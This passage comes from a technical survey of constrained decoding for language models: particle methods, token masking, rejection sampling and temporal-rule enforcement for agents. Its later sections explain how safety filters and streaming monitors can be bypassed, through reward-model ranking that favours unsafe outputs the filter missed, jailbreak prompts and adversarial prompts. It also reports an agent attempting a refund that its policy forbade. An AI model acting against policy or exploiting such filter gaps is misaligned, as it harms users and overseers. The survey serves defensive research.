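A hard constraint gives every failing output a score of exactly zero, and some of the theorems exclude scores of zero. Zhu and Lu's L bounds the factor by which a score can fall in one step, and no finite L allows a fall from a positive score to zero. Their guarantee therefore covers a hard constraint only if no output can fail. Giving invalid outputs a score of 0.001 instead would make the constraint soft and could raise L to about 1,000. At that value, the formula gives 5 × 10²¹ particles even with no Bellman error.

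Golowich and colleagues' formal setup also gives every output a positive reward, although they apply the framework to mathematics problems with rewards of 0 and 1. Their results differ in how well they carry over:

| Result | Does it still hold when outputs can score zero? |
|---|---|
| Main bound | Yes, if extinction counts as an error |
| Bound for a few bad scores | Yes, on the same condition |
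| Outer loop | Only if the twist is exactly zero on every text with no valid ending |
| SMC-RS | The distance bound holds, but the running time can be infinite |

The proof of the main bound still works if "no output" is treated as an extra outcome with probability zero under g. The outer loop has the same difficulty as VGB, because its theorem also requires the twist to be within a constant factor of the true value everywhere. SMC-RS runs until it has N accepted texts, so, like an alive filter, it may never finish.

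For positive rewards, Golowich and colleagues express D_h through the twist's average errors on the beginnings of outputs drawn from g. Dead ends also invalidate this formula under a hard constraint, because g contains none and the formula therefore omits the twist's scores for them. Suppose that half the model's outputs start with a dead end that the twist scores at 0.9, while the other half start with a sound beginning that it correctly scores at 0.09. The formula gives a divergence of 0, as if the twist were perfect, but the true value is 10. A developer who tests a twist only on beginnings of valid outputs would also miss its errors on dead ends.

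### From distance to violations and refusals

Because g never produces an invalid output, a sampler within total variation distance δ of g breaks the rule with probability at most δ. If the coverage is 2 and the divergences are 1, guaranteeing a probability of at most one in a million from the main bound alone would take 8 × 10¹⁸ particles.

An exact check of the finished text prevents all of these violations with almost no extra computation. The bound then limits how often the decoder fails to answer and how distorted its answers are. If "no output" counts as a possible result, at most a fraction δ of runs can end without an answer. The distribution of the remaining answers is also within δ of g, because leaving out the failed runs raises the probability of every returned text by the same factor. This can't increase the total amount by which texts fall short of their probability under g.

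Restarting makes failures to answer rarer, but it doesn't tighten the bound on distortion. If the bound allows a distance of 0.1, a kind of answer that makes up 8% of g, such as a warning to see a doctor, could disappear entirely.

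## Does masking forbidden tokens give a stronger guarantee?

Masking sets the probability of every forbidden next token to zero and rescales the rest. For rules that a finite automaton can express, one form of masking guarantees a valid output within a fixed number of tokens, in a single pass and with no risk of extinction. SMC alone can't guarantee this. But masking doesn't make the outputs follow the conditional distribution g, and the form in common use can reach the token limit before the output is complete.

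### Local masking

As a finite automaton reads a text, it moves between a fixed number of states, and it accepts the text if it stops in one that the designer has marked as accepting. Suppose that the output must be a JSON object with one whole number, such as {"x":42}, and that each brace, colon, name and digit is one token:

| Text so far | Permitted next tokens | Fewest tokens needed to finish |
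|---|---|---|
| nothing | { | 5 |
| { | "x" | 4 |
| {"x" | : | 3 |
| {"x": | any digit | 2 |
| {"x":4 | any digit or } | 1 |
| {"x":4} (accepting) | end of text | 0 |

Each row is one state. Before drawing each token, the decoder looks up the row for the current state and masks every token that row does not permit. This method, called local masking, forbids a token only if no valid output of any length begins with the resulting text.

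Because the number can be of any length, the decoder can reach the token limit before it closes the object, even though every digit is legal. Suppose the limit is seven tokens and, after the first digit, the model always gives another digit a probability of 0.9 and the closing brace 0.1. The decoder then has three chances to close the object, and it fails to do so 73% of the time (0.9³).

Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, give the example of a decoder that keeps writing opening braces. As far as they know, the standard open-source tools and OpenAI's service all use local masking and share this fault. Raising the token limit doesn't necessarily help. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) reports JSON tests with limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens. For every local masking method, the share of outputs that matched their schema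 barely changed and stayed well below 100%, because the decoder could keep opening nested objects and nothing steered it toward an ending. A final check would catch the incomplete outputs, so the fault means the system returns fewer answers, but the ones it returns are still valid.

### How local masking distorts probabilities

As the first section showed, local masking starts 90% of outputs with A in the A/B example, instead of one in 11. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) gives a general formula for this distortion. Masking divides the probability of each valid output by a product with one factor per step, where each factor is the total probability the model gives to the permitted tokens. If we treat everything after the first token as one step, that total is 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. Masking therefore raises the probability of a valid output starting with A from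 0.009 to 0.009/0.01 = 0.9, and of one starting with B from 0.09 to only 0.09/0.9 = 0.1. SMC cancels the distortion by multiplying each output's weight by the same product.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of the problem in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1, and it produced one about 90% of the time. They then used masking to enforce a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the five-digit strings starting with 1, and only 30% of the strings ended in 1. The model was about equally likely to start with 0 or 1, and after a 0 the mask forced it to write 00000, a string it would almost never have produced without the mask.

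A remedy called ASAp begins as local masking and learns from its own samples. Each time it generates a text, it records how much probability the mask removed at each step. This gives an upper bound on h, the chance that a partial text ends valid, which the decoder uses in its next attempt. In the A/B example, if the first text starts with A, the bound on h after A falls to 1%, so the decoder next draws A with probability 0.009/(0.009 + 0.1), or 8.3%. Once it has also drawn a B, it draws A with the correct probability, 1/11.

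Real texts branch at every token, so the bounds become exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples. The learning also has to start again for each new prompt, because the prompt changes the model's probabilities. ASAp is therefore better suited to drawing many outputs for one prompt than to answering each user once.

### Looking ahead within the token limit

Dang and colleagues solve the problem of unfinished outputs with global masking, which permits a token only if some valid output within the limit begins with the resulting text. It takes two calculations:

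1. Backward, once before generation. Mark the accepting states at the last position. At each earlier position, mark every state from which some token leads to a marked state at the next position.
2. Forward, at every step. Work out which state each candidate token would lead to, and mask the token unless that state has a mark at the new position.

Outputs shorter than the limit also count, because the method pads them with end tokens. Both calculations multiply matrices of zeros and ones, which graphics processors do quickly for the whole vocabulary at once.

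In the seven-token example, a decoder that has written three digits has one token left. Another digit would end the text in a non-accepting state, so the mask allows only the closing brace. The general proof is similar. If the starting state is marked, at least one token leads to another marked state, and the same is true of each state the decoder reaches until the text is complete. So the decoder can't reach a dead end, as long as the model gives every token nonzero probability.

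If the starting state has no mark, no valid output fits within the limit, and the decoder can report this with certainty before it generates anything. After extinction in SMC, by contrast, valid outputs may still exist.

Global masking doesn't fix the distorted probabilities, however, and it can introduce new distortion near the limit. For the seven-token example:

| Result | Local masking | Global masking | Conditional distribution g |
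|---|---|---|---|
| One digit | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.369 |
| Two digits | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.332 |
| Three digits | 0.081 | 0.810 | 0.299 |
| Unfinished | 0.729 | 0 | 0 |

The outputs that used to run past the limit now all become three-digit numbers. SMC would correct this by giving each three-digit particle a weight of 0.1, the probability of the forced brace, while the others keep a weight of 1. The shares would then return to those in the last column.

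A forced ending can be worse than an unfinished output. If the number is a payment and the model was writing 1000, the mask may close the object after 100. The result matches the schema, so nothing flags it as incomplete. With local masking, the unfinished output would have failed the final check and no payment would have gone out. A developer who uses global masking for consequential actions should probably set a generous limit and reject any output in which the mask left only a very unlikely ending.

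An automaton needs a fixed maximum depth for nested structures. *TruncProof* (Kato and Tarashima, 2026) applies a similar idea to JSON using a parser, which handles nesting directly. At each step, TruncProof estimates the fewest tokens needed to complete the text and keeps the output within the token limit.

### Adding probabilities to the mask

Global masking checks only whether a valid ending is possible from each state. Dang and colleagues also built a version that estimates how likely the model is to reach one. It uses a hidden Markov model, a much simpler kind of language model that moves at random between hidden states and draws each token using only the current hidden state. Because its future depends only on that hidden state, a program can calculate the total probability of all valid endings exactly under this simpler model. The backward pass works as before, but it computes probabilities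 instead of marking states.

In the seven-token example, the chance of closing the object in time is 0.271 after the first digit. A decoder using this value would write the brace immediately with probability 0.1/0.271, or 0.369, which is the correct share of one-digit numbers. This is the perfect twist from the earlier section. The hidden Markov model only approximates the large model, so SMC has to correct the errors in its estimates. To train the hidden Markov model, Dang and colleagues drew two million samples from the large model in about two hours on one processor, then trained it for up to three more hours.

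The comparison used 1,000 function-calling tasks, in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to call the right function with the right arguments. All the methods used SMC. With local masking as the proposal, 95.26% of the JSON outputs satisfied the constraint with 4 particles and 95.40% with 16. Global masking reached 100% with either number of particles, with or without the hidden Markov model. For Python-like function calls, local masking reached 98.12% with 4 particles and 99.20% with 16.

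The extra particles helped little with JSON. If a run failed only when all its particles did, and they failed independently and at the same rate on every prompt, going from 4 particles to 16 would have cut the failures from 4.74% to about one in 200,000. The failures probably cluster on certain prompts, where nearly every particle runs past the limit.

The particles had more effect on accuracy. The table includes a second test, in which the model wrote SQL queries and a query counted as correct if it returned the right data:

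| Task | Proposal | 1 particle | 4 particles | 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls (JSON) | Local masking | 66.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Function calls (JSON) | Global, with hidden Markov model | 66.5% | 70.5% | 71.5% |
| SQL | Local masking | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| SQL | Global masking | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| SQL | Global, with hidden Markov model | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

With one particle, looking ahead did not improve accuracy and slightly reduced it on SQL. Adding particles improved the results, bringing those for function calling closer to the results of rejection sampling, the exact method that Dang and colleagues used as their reference. In these tests, the validity of the outputs came from the mask rather than the particles.

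That division affects decoding time. Llama took 1.69 milliseconds per token without constraints, 1.83 with local masking and 1.86 with global masking. Adding the hidden Markov model raised the time to between 5.26 and 17.30 milliseconds, depending on that model's size. The smallest such model may still be worth the extra time where fidelity matters, since with 4 particles it was more accurate on function calls (70.2%) than local masking with 16 (69.7%). A developer who needs only a valid output can use one globally masked sample and skip the particles.

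### Rules that are slow to check

Masking is impractical when the checker is a slow program, such as a simulator or a full schema validator, because the decoder would have to run it on every candidate token. Lipkin and colleagues avoid most of these checks with adaptive weighted rejection sampling. For each new token, the decoder does the following:

1. Draw a token from the model and run the check.
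2. If the token fails, remove it from the vocabulary for this step and draw from the rest. Continue until a token passes, and keep that token.
3. Resume drawing from the tokens that haven't failed until one passes again. It may be the same one.
4. Multiply the particle's weight by (1 − r)/(n + 1), where r is the total probability of the tokens that failed before the first success and n is the number of failures in both rounds.

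The first two steps pick each token with the same probability as masking would. The other two estimate the total probability of the permitted tokens, which is needed to compute the particle's weight. Suppose there are only two tokens, a permitted one with probability 0.6 and a forbidden one with probability 0.4. The estimate is then 1 with probability 0.36, 0.5 with probability 0.24, and 0.3 with probability 0.4, so its average is exactly 0.6. Because the estimate is unbiased, it can replace the true value in SMC without changing the target distribution.

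The decoder typically checked only two or three tokens per step. On a task that required strings to match complicated patterns, the unweighted version took 0.13 seconds per output and full masking took 6.91 seconds, with similar accuracy. The method slows down when individual forbidden tokens are about as likely as all the permitted tokens combined, because the decoder then tends to draw many forbidden tokens before a permitted one. It can't loop forever, since it never draws a failed token twice.

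Lipkin and colleagues' JSON test directly measures how often the output satisfied its schema:

| Method | Outputs that satisfied the schema | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 68.3% | 2.37 |
| Masking by rejection, one output | 78.1% | 3.78 |
| Ten complete outputs, invalid ones discarded | 84.5% | 6.24 |
| SMC, with the check applied after each draw, 10 particles | 86.6% | 6.31 |
| SMC with adaptive weighted rejection sampling, 5 particles | 90.3% | 10.51 |

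The last method still failed about one task in ten. Its checker could detect only some schema violations before the document was complete, so a document could pass every check along the way and still be invalid at the end. Particles help most when the checker can't detect every partial text that has no valid continuation. On molecules and pattern matching, where the check rejected exactly those texts, a single masked output scored as well as five weighted particles.

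### Which rules a mask can enforce

An automaton's states are its only memory. They are enough to enforce maximum lengths and rules on the order of events, as well as the banned strings and fixed formats mentioned earlier. Unlimited nesting requires a context-free grammar, which adds a stack to track which brackets are still open. Even such a grammar can't enforce that a program declares every variable before using it if the names can be arbitrary.

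An automaton can also need too many states to fit in memory. A deterministic automaton is always in one state, while a nondeterministic one can be in several at once and often needs far fewer states. For the SQL grammar that Dang and colleagues used, the character-level nondeterministic automaton had 7,999 states and the deterministic one had 57,263. When they converted the automata to read tokens, the nondeterministic one grew to 31,858 states, and the computer ran out of memory while building the deterministic one.

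They also describe a function with optional inputs x₁ to xₙ and y₁ to yₙ, where a call must include at least one matching pair. If the x inputs come first, a deterministic automaton needs a separate state for each of the 2ⁿ combinations that may have appeared, which is over a million when n is 20. A nondeterministic automaton can follow each possible pair separately, so its size grows only in proportion to n.

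*AGDecode* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) extends masking to what a program does when it runs. It made a model write C code that doesn't divide by zero, read uninitialized variables or follow null pointers, which point to no valid memory. For each candidate token, a logic solver tries to determine whether the program still has a safe completion. In one example, the model had written a line checking that the pointer "arr" was not null. When the researchers deleted that line, the decoder blocked the bracket that would have read from "arr".

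On 77 programming tasks, between 22% and 25% of the solver's checks hit the five-second time limit. The decoder can treat these as failures, which keeps the guarantee but discards safe programs, or it can accept the token, since a later check might determine whether the program is safe. The experiments used the second option. Successful checks typically took one to two seconds, about a thousand times as long as global masking takes to produce a whole token. The decoder also got stuck in partial programs that it couldn't repair. Once the model had written the symbol for following a pointer, it needed a pointer that the program had already shown to be safe, and often there wasn't one.

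Rules about the meaning of ordinary prose are much harder to enforce with a mask. The mask must determine exactly whether a partial text can still end acceptably, and prose almost always can. Even detailed instructions for making a poison could, in principle, continue with a statement that every step above is wrong. A correct mask would therefore permit nearly everything until the last few tokens, then force an ending to which the model assigns very low probability. A stricter mask, such as a list of banned words, would block harmless texts and miss paraphrases. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) makes a related distinction between requirements, which are abstract goals nobody can verify, and formal specifications, which software outside the agent can enforce.

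One exception is a system that chooses from a fixed set of approved replies. An automaton can enforce this restriction exactly, but the model then can't write anything new.

### Temporal rules for agents

Exact safety rules are much easier to write for agents, because software can record every tool call with its inputs and results. Many of these rules restrict the sequence of calls, such as "Never look up an order before confirming the customer's identity". In linear temporal logic, this is (¬lookup) W authenticate, where ¬ means "not" and W means that the left side must hold until the right side does, or forever if the right side never does.

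*Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes that every formula of this logic, interpreted over finite sequences, translates into a deterministic finite automaton. The automaton for the rule above needs a state for before authentication, a state for after it, and a dead state for violations. A decoder can then mask actions the same way it masks tokens. *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* uses such formulas to prevent wasted work as well as violations. One forbids the agent from re-evaluating a candidate grammar unless the test strings have changed. Efficiency rules of this kind, together with a time limit, made the agent 3.8 times faster.

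Real policies also depend on data. For example, the authenticated customer must be the one who placed the order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) handles this with a system called Agent-C. When the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C retrieves the relevant facts from the database, and a logic solver tests whether the call would break any rule. If it would, the decoder goes back to the start of the call and tries again. After too many failures, it issues an error message instead.

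In simulated retail and airline customer service, Agent-C kept every run within the rules, including those where the customer tried to get around them. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the policy in its instructions and still attempted the refund, while the same model with Agent-C passed the case to a human. Overall, Sonnet's compliance rose from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of tasks it completed within the rules rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. The 100% is unsurprising because Agent-C blocks every call that its solver can't approve. The increase in completed tasks is better evidence that Agent-C works well, since blocking calls could easily have prevented the agent from finishing its tasks.

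A rule that requires a future action is harder to enforce by blocking. If an agent must read back every file it writes, no individual call violates the rule, but the agent can still break it by stopping too early. *Soteria* (He, Desai et al., 2026) has the model write a plan first. A program verifier then checks that every route to completion includes the required steps, much as the backward pass checks that a text can still end validly. A monitor also checks each call during execution. Unlike a decoder, which chooses every token of a text, an agent can't choose what its tools return, so no plan can make it comply if the file system fails after the write.

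Across 207 tasks and four models, Soteria had no violations, while the other methods had violations in at least 7% of runs on every benchmark. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88% of the airline tasks and 90% of the retail tasks, but only 19% of the long tasks involving files and documents. Without safeguards, the model completed 30% of those long tasks, but only 12% without a violation.

For each benchmark, a language model drafted the rules and people checked them, which took a few hours. He and colleagues corrected some wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing the results, so even a careful first version let some violations through. Both systems also check only tool calls, so an agent that follows every rule about refunds can still misstate the refund policy in a message to a customer.

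## Does generating first and filtering afterwards give a stronger guarantee?

Rejection sampling, which draws complete outputs until one passes, has perfect validity and fidelity if the checker is exact. Masking and SMC generally can't achieve both, but rejection sampling can take a very long time to produce an answer.

### Why the outputs follow g

The chance that the first attempt produces a particular valid output y is p(y). The chance that the first attempt fails and the second produces y is (1 − Z) × p(y), and so on. Adding up all the attempts gives:

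p(y) × [1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …] = p(y)/Z = g(y)

Getting a valid output takes 1/Z attempts on average, which is about 10 in the A/B example and a million if only one output in a million is valid. The number also varies a lot between requests. In the one-in-a-million case, about one request in 20 takes more than three million attempts.

### What a cap on attempts changes

A real service has to stop somewhere. If it gives up after T attempts, it returns nothing with probability (1 − Z)^T:

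| Acceptance probability Z | Average attempts without a cap | No answer after 100 attempts | Cap needed to answer 99% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | almost never | 7 |
| 0.099 (A/B example) | 10 | 0.003% | 45 |
| 0.004 (SQLite files) | 250 | 67% | 1,149 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 4.6 million |

Capping the number of attempts leaves some requests unanswered, but the answers that do arrive still follow g, because an output that passes on the third attempt has the same distribution as one that passes on the thirtieth. With SMC, a small budget also distorts the distribution of the answers.

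A service can run all T attempts at once to save time, as long as it picks at random among those that pass. If it returns whichever valid output finishes first, it will favor short ones.

Choosing the cap is difficult because Z differs between prompts and isn't known in advance. *SAFER* (2025) describes a way to set the cap from data. The developer draws s outputs for each of a set of test questions and counts how many questions have no acceptable output. A statistical bound turns this count into an upper limit on the true failure rate. For example, if 3 questions out of 1,000 have no acceptable output, the true rate is below about 0.8% with 95% confidence. The method picks the smallest s that keeps this limit within the target, and abstains if even the largest s allowed doesn't. The bound applies to the average failure rate over questions like those in the test set, so it doesn't cover a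 user who writes unusually difficult prompts.

### Why a model can't simply learn g

Rejection sampling would be unnecessary if a language model could generate from g directly, one token at a time. Kim and colleagues prove that, for some rules, no efficient model can do this unless P = NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that the two classes differ.

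The proof uses a logic puzzle called 3SAT, which asks whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. One such list is "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" and "not x₁ or not x₃". Setting the three variables to 1, 1, 0 satisfies both conditions, while 0, 1, 0 fails the first. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Take a model that writes puzzles followed by proposed solutions, some right and some wrong.
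2. Let the checker accept an output only if the solution is right, which it can test quickly.
3. Under g, a puzzle then has a positive probability exactly when it has a solution.
4. Suppose that an efficient model matched g. Anyone could give it a puzzle and multiply its probabilities for the puzzle's tokens. A result of zero would mean that the puzzle has no solution.

This would solve 3SAT in polynomial time, and since every problem in NP can be rewritten as a 3SAT puzzle, P would equal NP.

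The proof depends only on which outputs have a positive probability, so it also rules out an efficient perfect twist and an efficient mask that permits exactly the tokens that can lead to a valid ending. But the theorem covers the worst case, so the rules developers care about may not be this hard. For example, an automaton can efficiently compute an exact mask for banned strings.

### Training a better proposal

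Kim and colleagues' own method, GUARD, trains a model to approximate g and then applies rejection sampling to that model's outputs. Call the trained model q and its acceptance probability Z_q, and let r be the distribution of its outputs that pass. For any valid output, r(y) = q(y)/Z_q, and therefore:

g(y)/q(y) = [g(y)/r(y)] × (1/Z_q)

Taking logarithms and averaging over outputs drawn from g gives their second theorem, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

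KL(g‖q) = KL(g‖r) − log Z_q

The left side is the trained model's divergence from g. On the right, KL(g‖r) measures the distortion in the returned outputs, and −log Z_q is the logarithm of the average number of attempts, 1/Z_q. Neither term on the right can be negative, so training that reduces the left side lowers the upper limit on both.

Suppose training makes the model in the A/B example start with A and B equally often and changes nothing else. The acceptance probability rises from 0.099 to 0.455, so the average number of attempts falls from 10 to 2.2. But only 1.1% of the returned outputs now start with A, compared with 9.1% under g. The total divergence is about 0.90, of which about 0.12 is distortion.

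The sampler could remove this distortion by accepting every valid A text but only one in nine valid B texts. That would take 18 attempts on average, more than rejection sampling from the original model.

Kim and colleagues tested GUARD on two rules that the original models rarely satisfied. In one test, Gemma-2B wrote 30 tokens that had to contain the string "amazing". In the other, a version of GPT-2 trained on short stories continued a sad opening, and a classifier had to score the last sentence above 0.98 for positive sentiment.

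| Rule | Acceptance, original model | Acceptance, trained model | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "amazing" | 0.0023 | 0.416 | 435 before, 2.4 after |
| Positive ending | 0.005 | 0.306 | 200 before, 3.3 after |

The final check guaranteed that all the returned texts passed. In the "amazing" test, their divergence from g was 0.633. Kim and colleagues also tried a simple rule that forced "amazing" as the last token whenever it had not already appeared. This rule always produced a valid text on the first attempt, but its divergence was 6.06, almost the same as the original model's (6.07).

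Prompting the model to include the word "amazing" raised the acceptance rate without training, but it made the texts more alike and moved the word toward the beginning. In the stories, prompting for a happy ending made the mood change abruptly. The best results came from using such a prompt to collect the first valid examples and then training the model toward g.

Training for the "amazing" rule used 800,000 sampled outputs. It saves about 433 attempts per answer, so it takes roughly 1,850 answers to recover those samples, not counting the computation for the training updates. The story test used only five openings, so it is weak evidence on whether one trained model would work for every prompt.

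### Learning from failed attempts

Plain rejection sampling can repeat the same mistake many times. Parys and colleagues avoid this with constrained adaptive rejection sampling (CARS). After each attempt, the program records which beginnings can't lead to a valid output and excludes them from later attempts.

In one example, a model that should write sums such as 0+1 writes "0++". Blocking only outputs that begin this way removes 9% of the model's probability. CARS also blocks every other token that would have broken the rule along the way, which removes 63%. Unlike ASAp, the adaptive masking method described earlier, CARS discards failed attempts instead of forcing them to end validly, so the outputs it returns still follow g exactly.

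Plain rejection sampling needed an average of 793 attempts to collect 100 valid molecules, while CARS needed 183. Plain rejection sampling did not produce 100 valid XML test files within 2,000 attempts, while CARS took 440.

CARS saves much less when violations become visible only late in the text. Parys and colleagues give the example of a rule that requires a particular token at position 20. Each failure rules out only one of a vast number of 19-token beginnings, so the next attempt is barely more likely to succeed. Many rules about the meaning of prose probably have the same problem.

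### Picking the best of N outputs

Best-of-N sampling draws N complete outputs and returns the one with the highest score, usually from a reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer. This doesn't guarantee a valid output, because all N outputs may break the rule, and even when some are valid, an invalid one may score higher.

Developers can fix this by discarding every output that fails the checker before ranking the rest, and returning nothing if none is left. With an exact checker, any output returned is valid, but the returned outputs don't follow g. If 32 outputs pass, the method returns one from the top 1% of valid outputs about 28% of the time. A user who wants a good answer may prefer this, but a developer generating varied test cases probably won't.

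Ranking becomes a safety problem if the checker sometimes passes unsafe outputs, because the reward model may prefer exactly those. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) tested this in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 714 harmful prompts, drew 256 responses to each, and filtered them with the safety classifier Llama Guard. A separate classifier then judged whether the returned response was unsafe:

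| How the method picks among responses that pass | Unsafe responses, N = 1 | Unsafe responses, N = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score from the Beaver reward model | 9.1% | 13.4% |
| Highest score from the Skywork reward model | 9.1% | 6.8% |

The candidates and the filter were the same in both rows, so the difference comes entirely from the ranking. With Beaver at N = 256, an unsafe response outscored an available safe one in 11.7% of cases, while there was no safe response in only 1.6%. Picking at random among the responses that passed did not produce this growth in unsafe answers. Wachi and colleagues also prove that if unsafe responses dominate the highest scores, the probability of returning one approaches 1 as N grows, however rarely the filter makes a mistake.

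This is a reason to be careful with SMC programs that return the highest-scoring particle. In their mathematics tests, Golowich and colleagues picked the final particle with the highest reward score, which makes sense when any correct answer will do. In a safety filter, the same choice could favor outputs that the checker wrongly rates as safe.

### SMC and rejection sampling at equal cost

If SMC also ends with an exact check, both methods guarantee validity. The choice between them then depends on how much computation each needs to find an answer and how closely its answers follow g.

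SMC saves the most when the checker can detect violations early and there are many chances to fail. Suppose that a text has 20 checkpoints and passes each with probability 0.7, so that only one text in 1,253 passes them all:

| Method | Text segments generated | Requests with no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection, checking only finished texts | 25,000 on average | 0%, without a cap |
| Rejection, abandoning a text at its first violation | 4,200 on average | 0%, without a cap |
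| SMC with 8 particles | 160 | 0.13% |

Abandoning bad texts early means each failed attempt uses less computation, but the next attempt still has to start from the beginning. Resampling lets SMC avoid restarting.

This advantage disappears if the checker works only on finished texts and SMC uses the plain model without a twist. Rejection sampling then takes less compute because it can stop as soon as one output passes. In the A/B example, rejection sampling with a cap of 45 attempts generates 10 outputs on average, while SMC with 45 particles always generates 45. Both fail to answer about 1% of requests.

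A fixed number of particles is also wasteful when most outputs are valid. In Parys and colleagues' test on SQL queries, plain rejection sampling needed 2.06 outputs per query and CARS needed 1.11, while SMC with 10 particles generated 10. Plain rejection sampling and SMC were almost equally accurate, at 57.6% and 56.7%.

Besides the JSON test described earlier, Lipkin and colleagues compared the two approaches on four other tasks. SMC here applied the check after each draw, without adaptive weighted rejection sampling. The table gives average scores, with seconds per task in brackets:

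| Task | Ten outputs, invalid ones discarded | SMC with 10 particles |
|---|---|---|
| SQL queries | 0.600 (2.76) | 0.596 (2.89) |
| Planning goals | 0.205 (4.55) | 0.479 (3.20) |
| Molecules | 0.539 (1.96) | 0.549 (2.04) |
| Pattern matching | 0.781 (0.28) | 0.796 (0.20) |

Only the planning result shows a clear difference in score. The model alone got 3.2% of the planning goals right, compared with 53% of the SQL queries. Early pruning therefore had many wrong planning goals to remove, and it could do so because the checker could simulate a plan against a partly written goal.

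### What correlated particles cost

Unlike particles, independent attempts don't share ancestors, so one bad beginning can't ruin all of them. *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models* (2026) notes that resampling fills the population with dependent copies where the weights have collapsed.

Suppose that half of all beginnings have no valid ending, and the other half lead to a valid ending 20% of the time. The checker can't distinguish the two kinds until the output is complete. With 32 independent outputs, the chance that all of them fail is 3.4%. If all 32 particles share one beginning, that chance rises to 50%. Adding more particles with the same beginning doesn't help, but a second, independent run would halve the failure rate.

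Correlation between particles also matters to anyone who needs many outputs. A hundred accepted outputs from rejection sampling are independent samples from g, but a hundred particles from one SMC run may be variations on a few texts. A developer who uses those particles to estimate how often valid answers contain some error could get a very misleading estimate.

A reasonable compromise is to try rejection sampling first and use SMC only if every attempt is rejected. With 10 attempts in the A/B example, about 35% of requests would go on to SMC. The answers to the other 65% follow g exactly, so if SMC always returns an answer, the total variation distance from g is 35% of what it would be with SMC alone. Requests with a high acceptance probability also finish quickly, so SMC is used mostly for the harder ones.

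### Showing text before the final check

A final check needs the finished text, but chat services often show a response while the model is still writing it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026) describes two modes in Amazon's Bedrock service. By default, the service checks each chunk of text before sending it. In the other mode, it sends chunks immediately and checks them in the background. AWS warns that users may then see inappropriate content before the scan finishes, although the service blocks the chunks that follow. Microsoft (2023) gave a similar warning about its background filtering and limited the feature to approved customers.

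Faster detection reduces the exposure but doesn't remove it. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) presents a monitor that reads responses as they appear. It scored above 95%, comparable to detectors that read the whole response, after seeing an average of 18% of the tokens, or about 90 words of a 500-word response. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) tests monitors on 813 unsafe responses and counts a warning as on time if it comes by the last token of the unsafe passage, so a user could have read nearly the whole passage before an "on time" warning.

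A short delay is enough to enforce some exact rules. If the banned string has 20 characters, a service that always holds back the latest 19 can stop before the user sees any of it. A short delay isn't enough for a rule about the whole text, such as requiring a program to pass its tests.

Streaming also removes the main advantage of rejection sampling, because the service cannot discard text the user has already seen. If it shows the first token in the A/B example and then retries only the rest, 90% of the answers start with A, the same distortion as with local masking. This approach also takes longer, because finding a valid ending after A takes 100 attempts on average.

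SMC has a similar limitation, but it can safely show any text that all its particles share. With 32 particles and resampling after every token, this would typically delay the output by about 60 tokens. But if all the particles later fail, the user is left with the beginning of an answer that the decoder can't complete.

Tool calls avoid most of these difficulties, because nobody needs to read a call while the model is writing it. The software can check the complete call and retry it if the check fails, as Agent-C does. This works for one call at a time but not for a whole task, because an agent that has already sent a payment can't discard that step and start again.

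## Can a guarantee hold for every prompt, including hostile ones?

An exact check of the finished text guarantees validity for every prompt, because the result depends only on the output. Most of the other guarantees apply to one prompt at a time. The acceptance probability Z, the accuracy of a twist, and the number of particles a decoder needs all change with the prompt, and a hostile user can look for the prompt that makes them worst. Some rules, such as "discuss only medicine", also have no exact checker. Some researchers have therefore tried to limit the probability of a bad output directly, whatever the prompt.

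### Why average violation rates mislead

Suppose one prompt in a million makes a model break a rule 90% of the time, and no other prompt ever does. The average violation rate across all prompts is 9 in 10 million, but anyone who finds that one prompt can get a violation 90% of the time.

Real models vary widely between prompts too. *Lumos* (2025) computed bounds on the chance of a safe answer when a prompt includes a jailbreak, meaning text designed to get around a model's safety training. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the chance was at least 54% on seven of ten prompts and at most 21% on the other three. *BEAVER* (2025) paired requests with adversarial instructions. Its privacy test counted a pair as risky if it gave the model more than a 10% chance of outputting an address from the leaked Enron data. For each of five models, at least 42% of the pairs were risky, with 95% confidence.

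A hostile prompt can also make a good twist harmful. Suppose a decoder uses the exact twist from the A/B example to propose the first token, so it draws B ten times out of eleven. A user then finds a prompt that leaves the model's odds of A and B unchanged but swaps their chances of ending valid, to 0.9 after A and 0.01 after B. The probability that an ordinary output is valid, Z, is now 0.811, so the chance that four ordinary outputs all fail is only 0.13%. If the twist still gives its old scores, the chance that four guided particles all fail is 68%, and when they do, the user gets no answer.

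Statistical guarantees such as SAFER's don't cover a user who seeks out difficult prompts. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) derives certificates with the same limit for language models that judge whether text is safe. The test prompts can include jailbreaks, but prompts after deployment must follow the same distribution.

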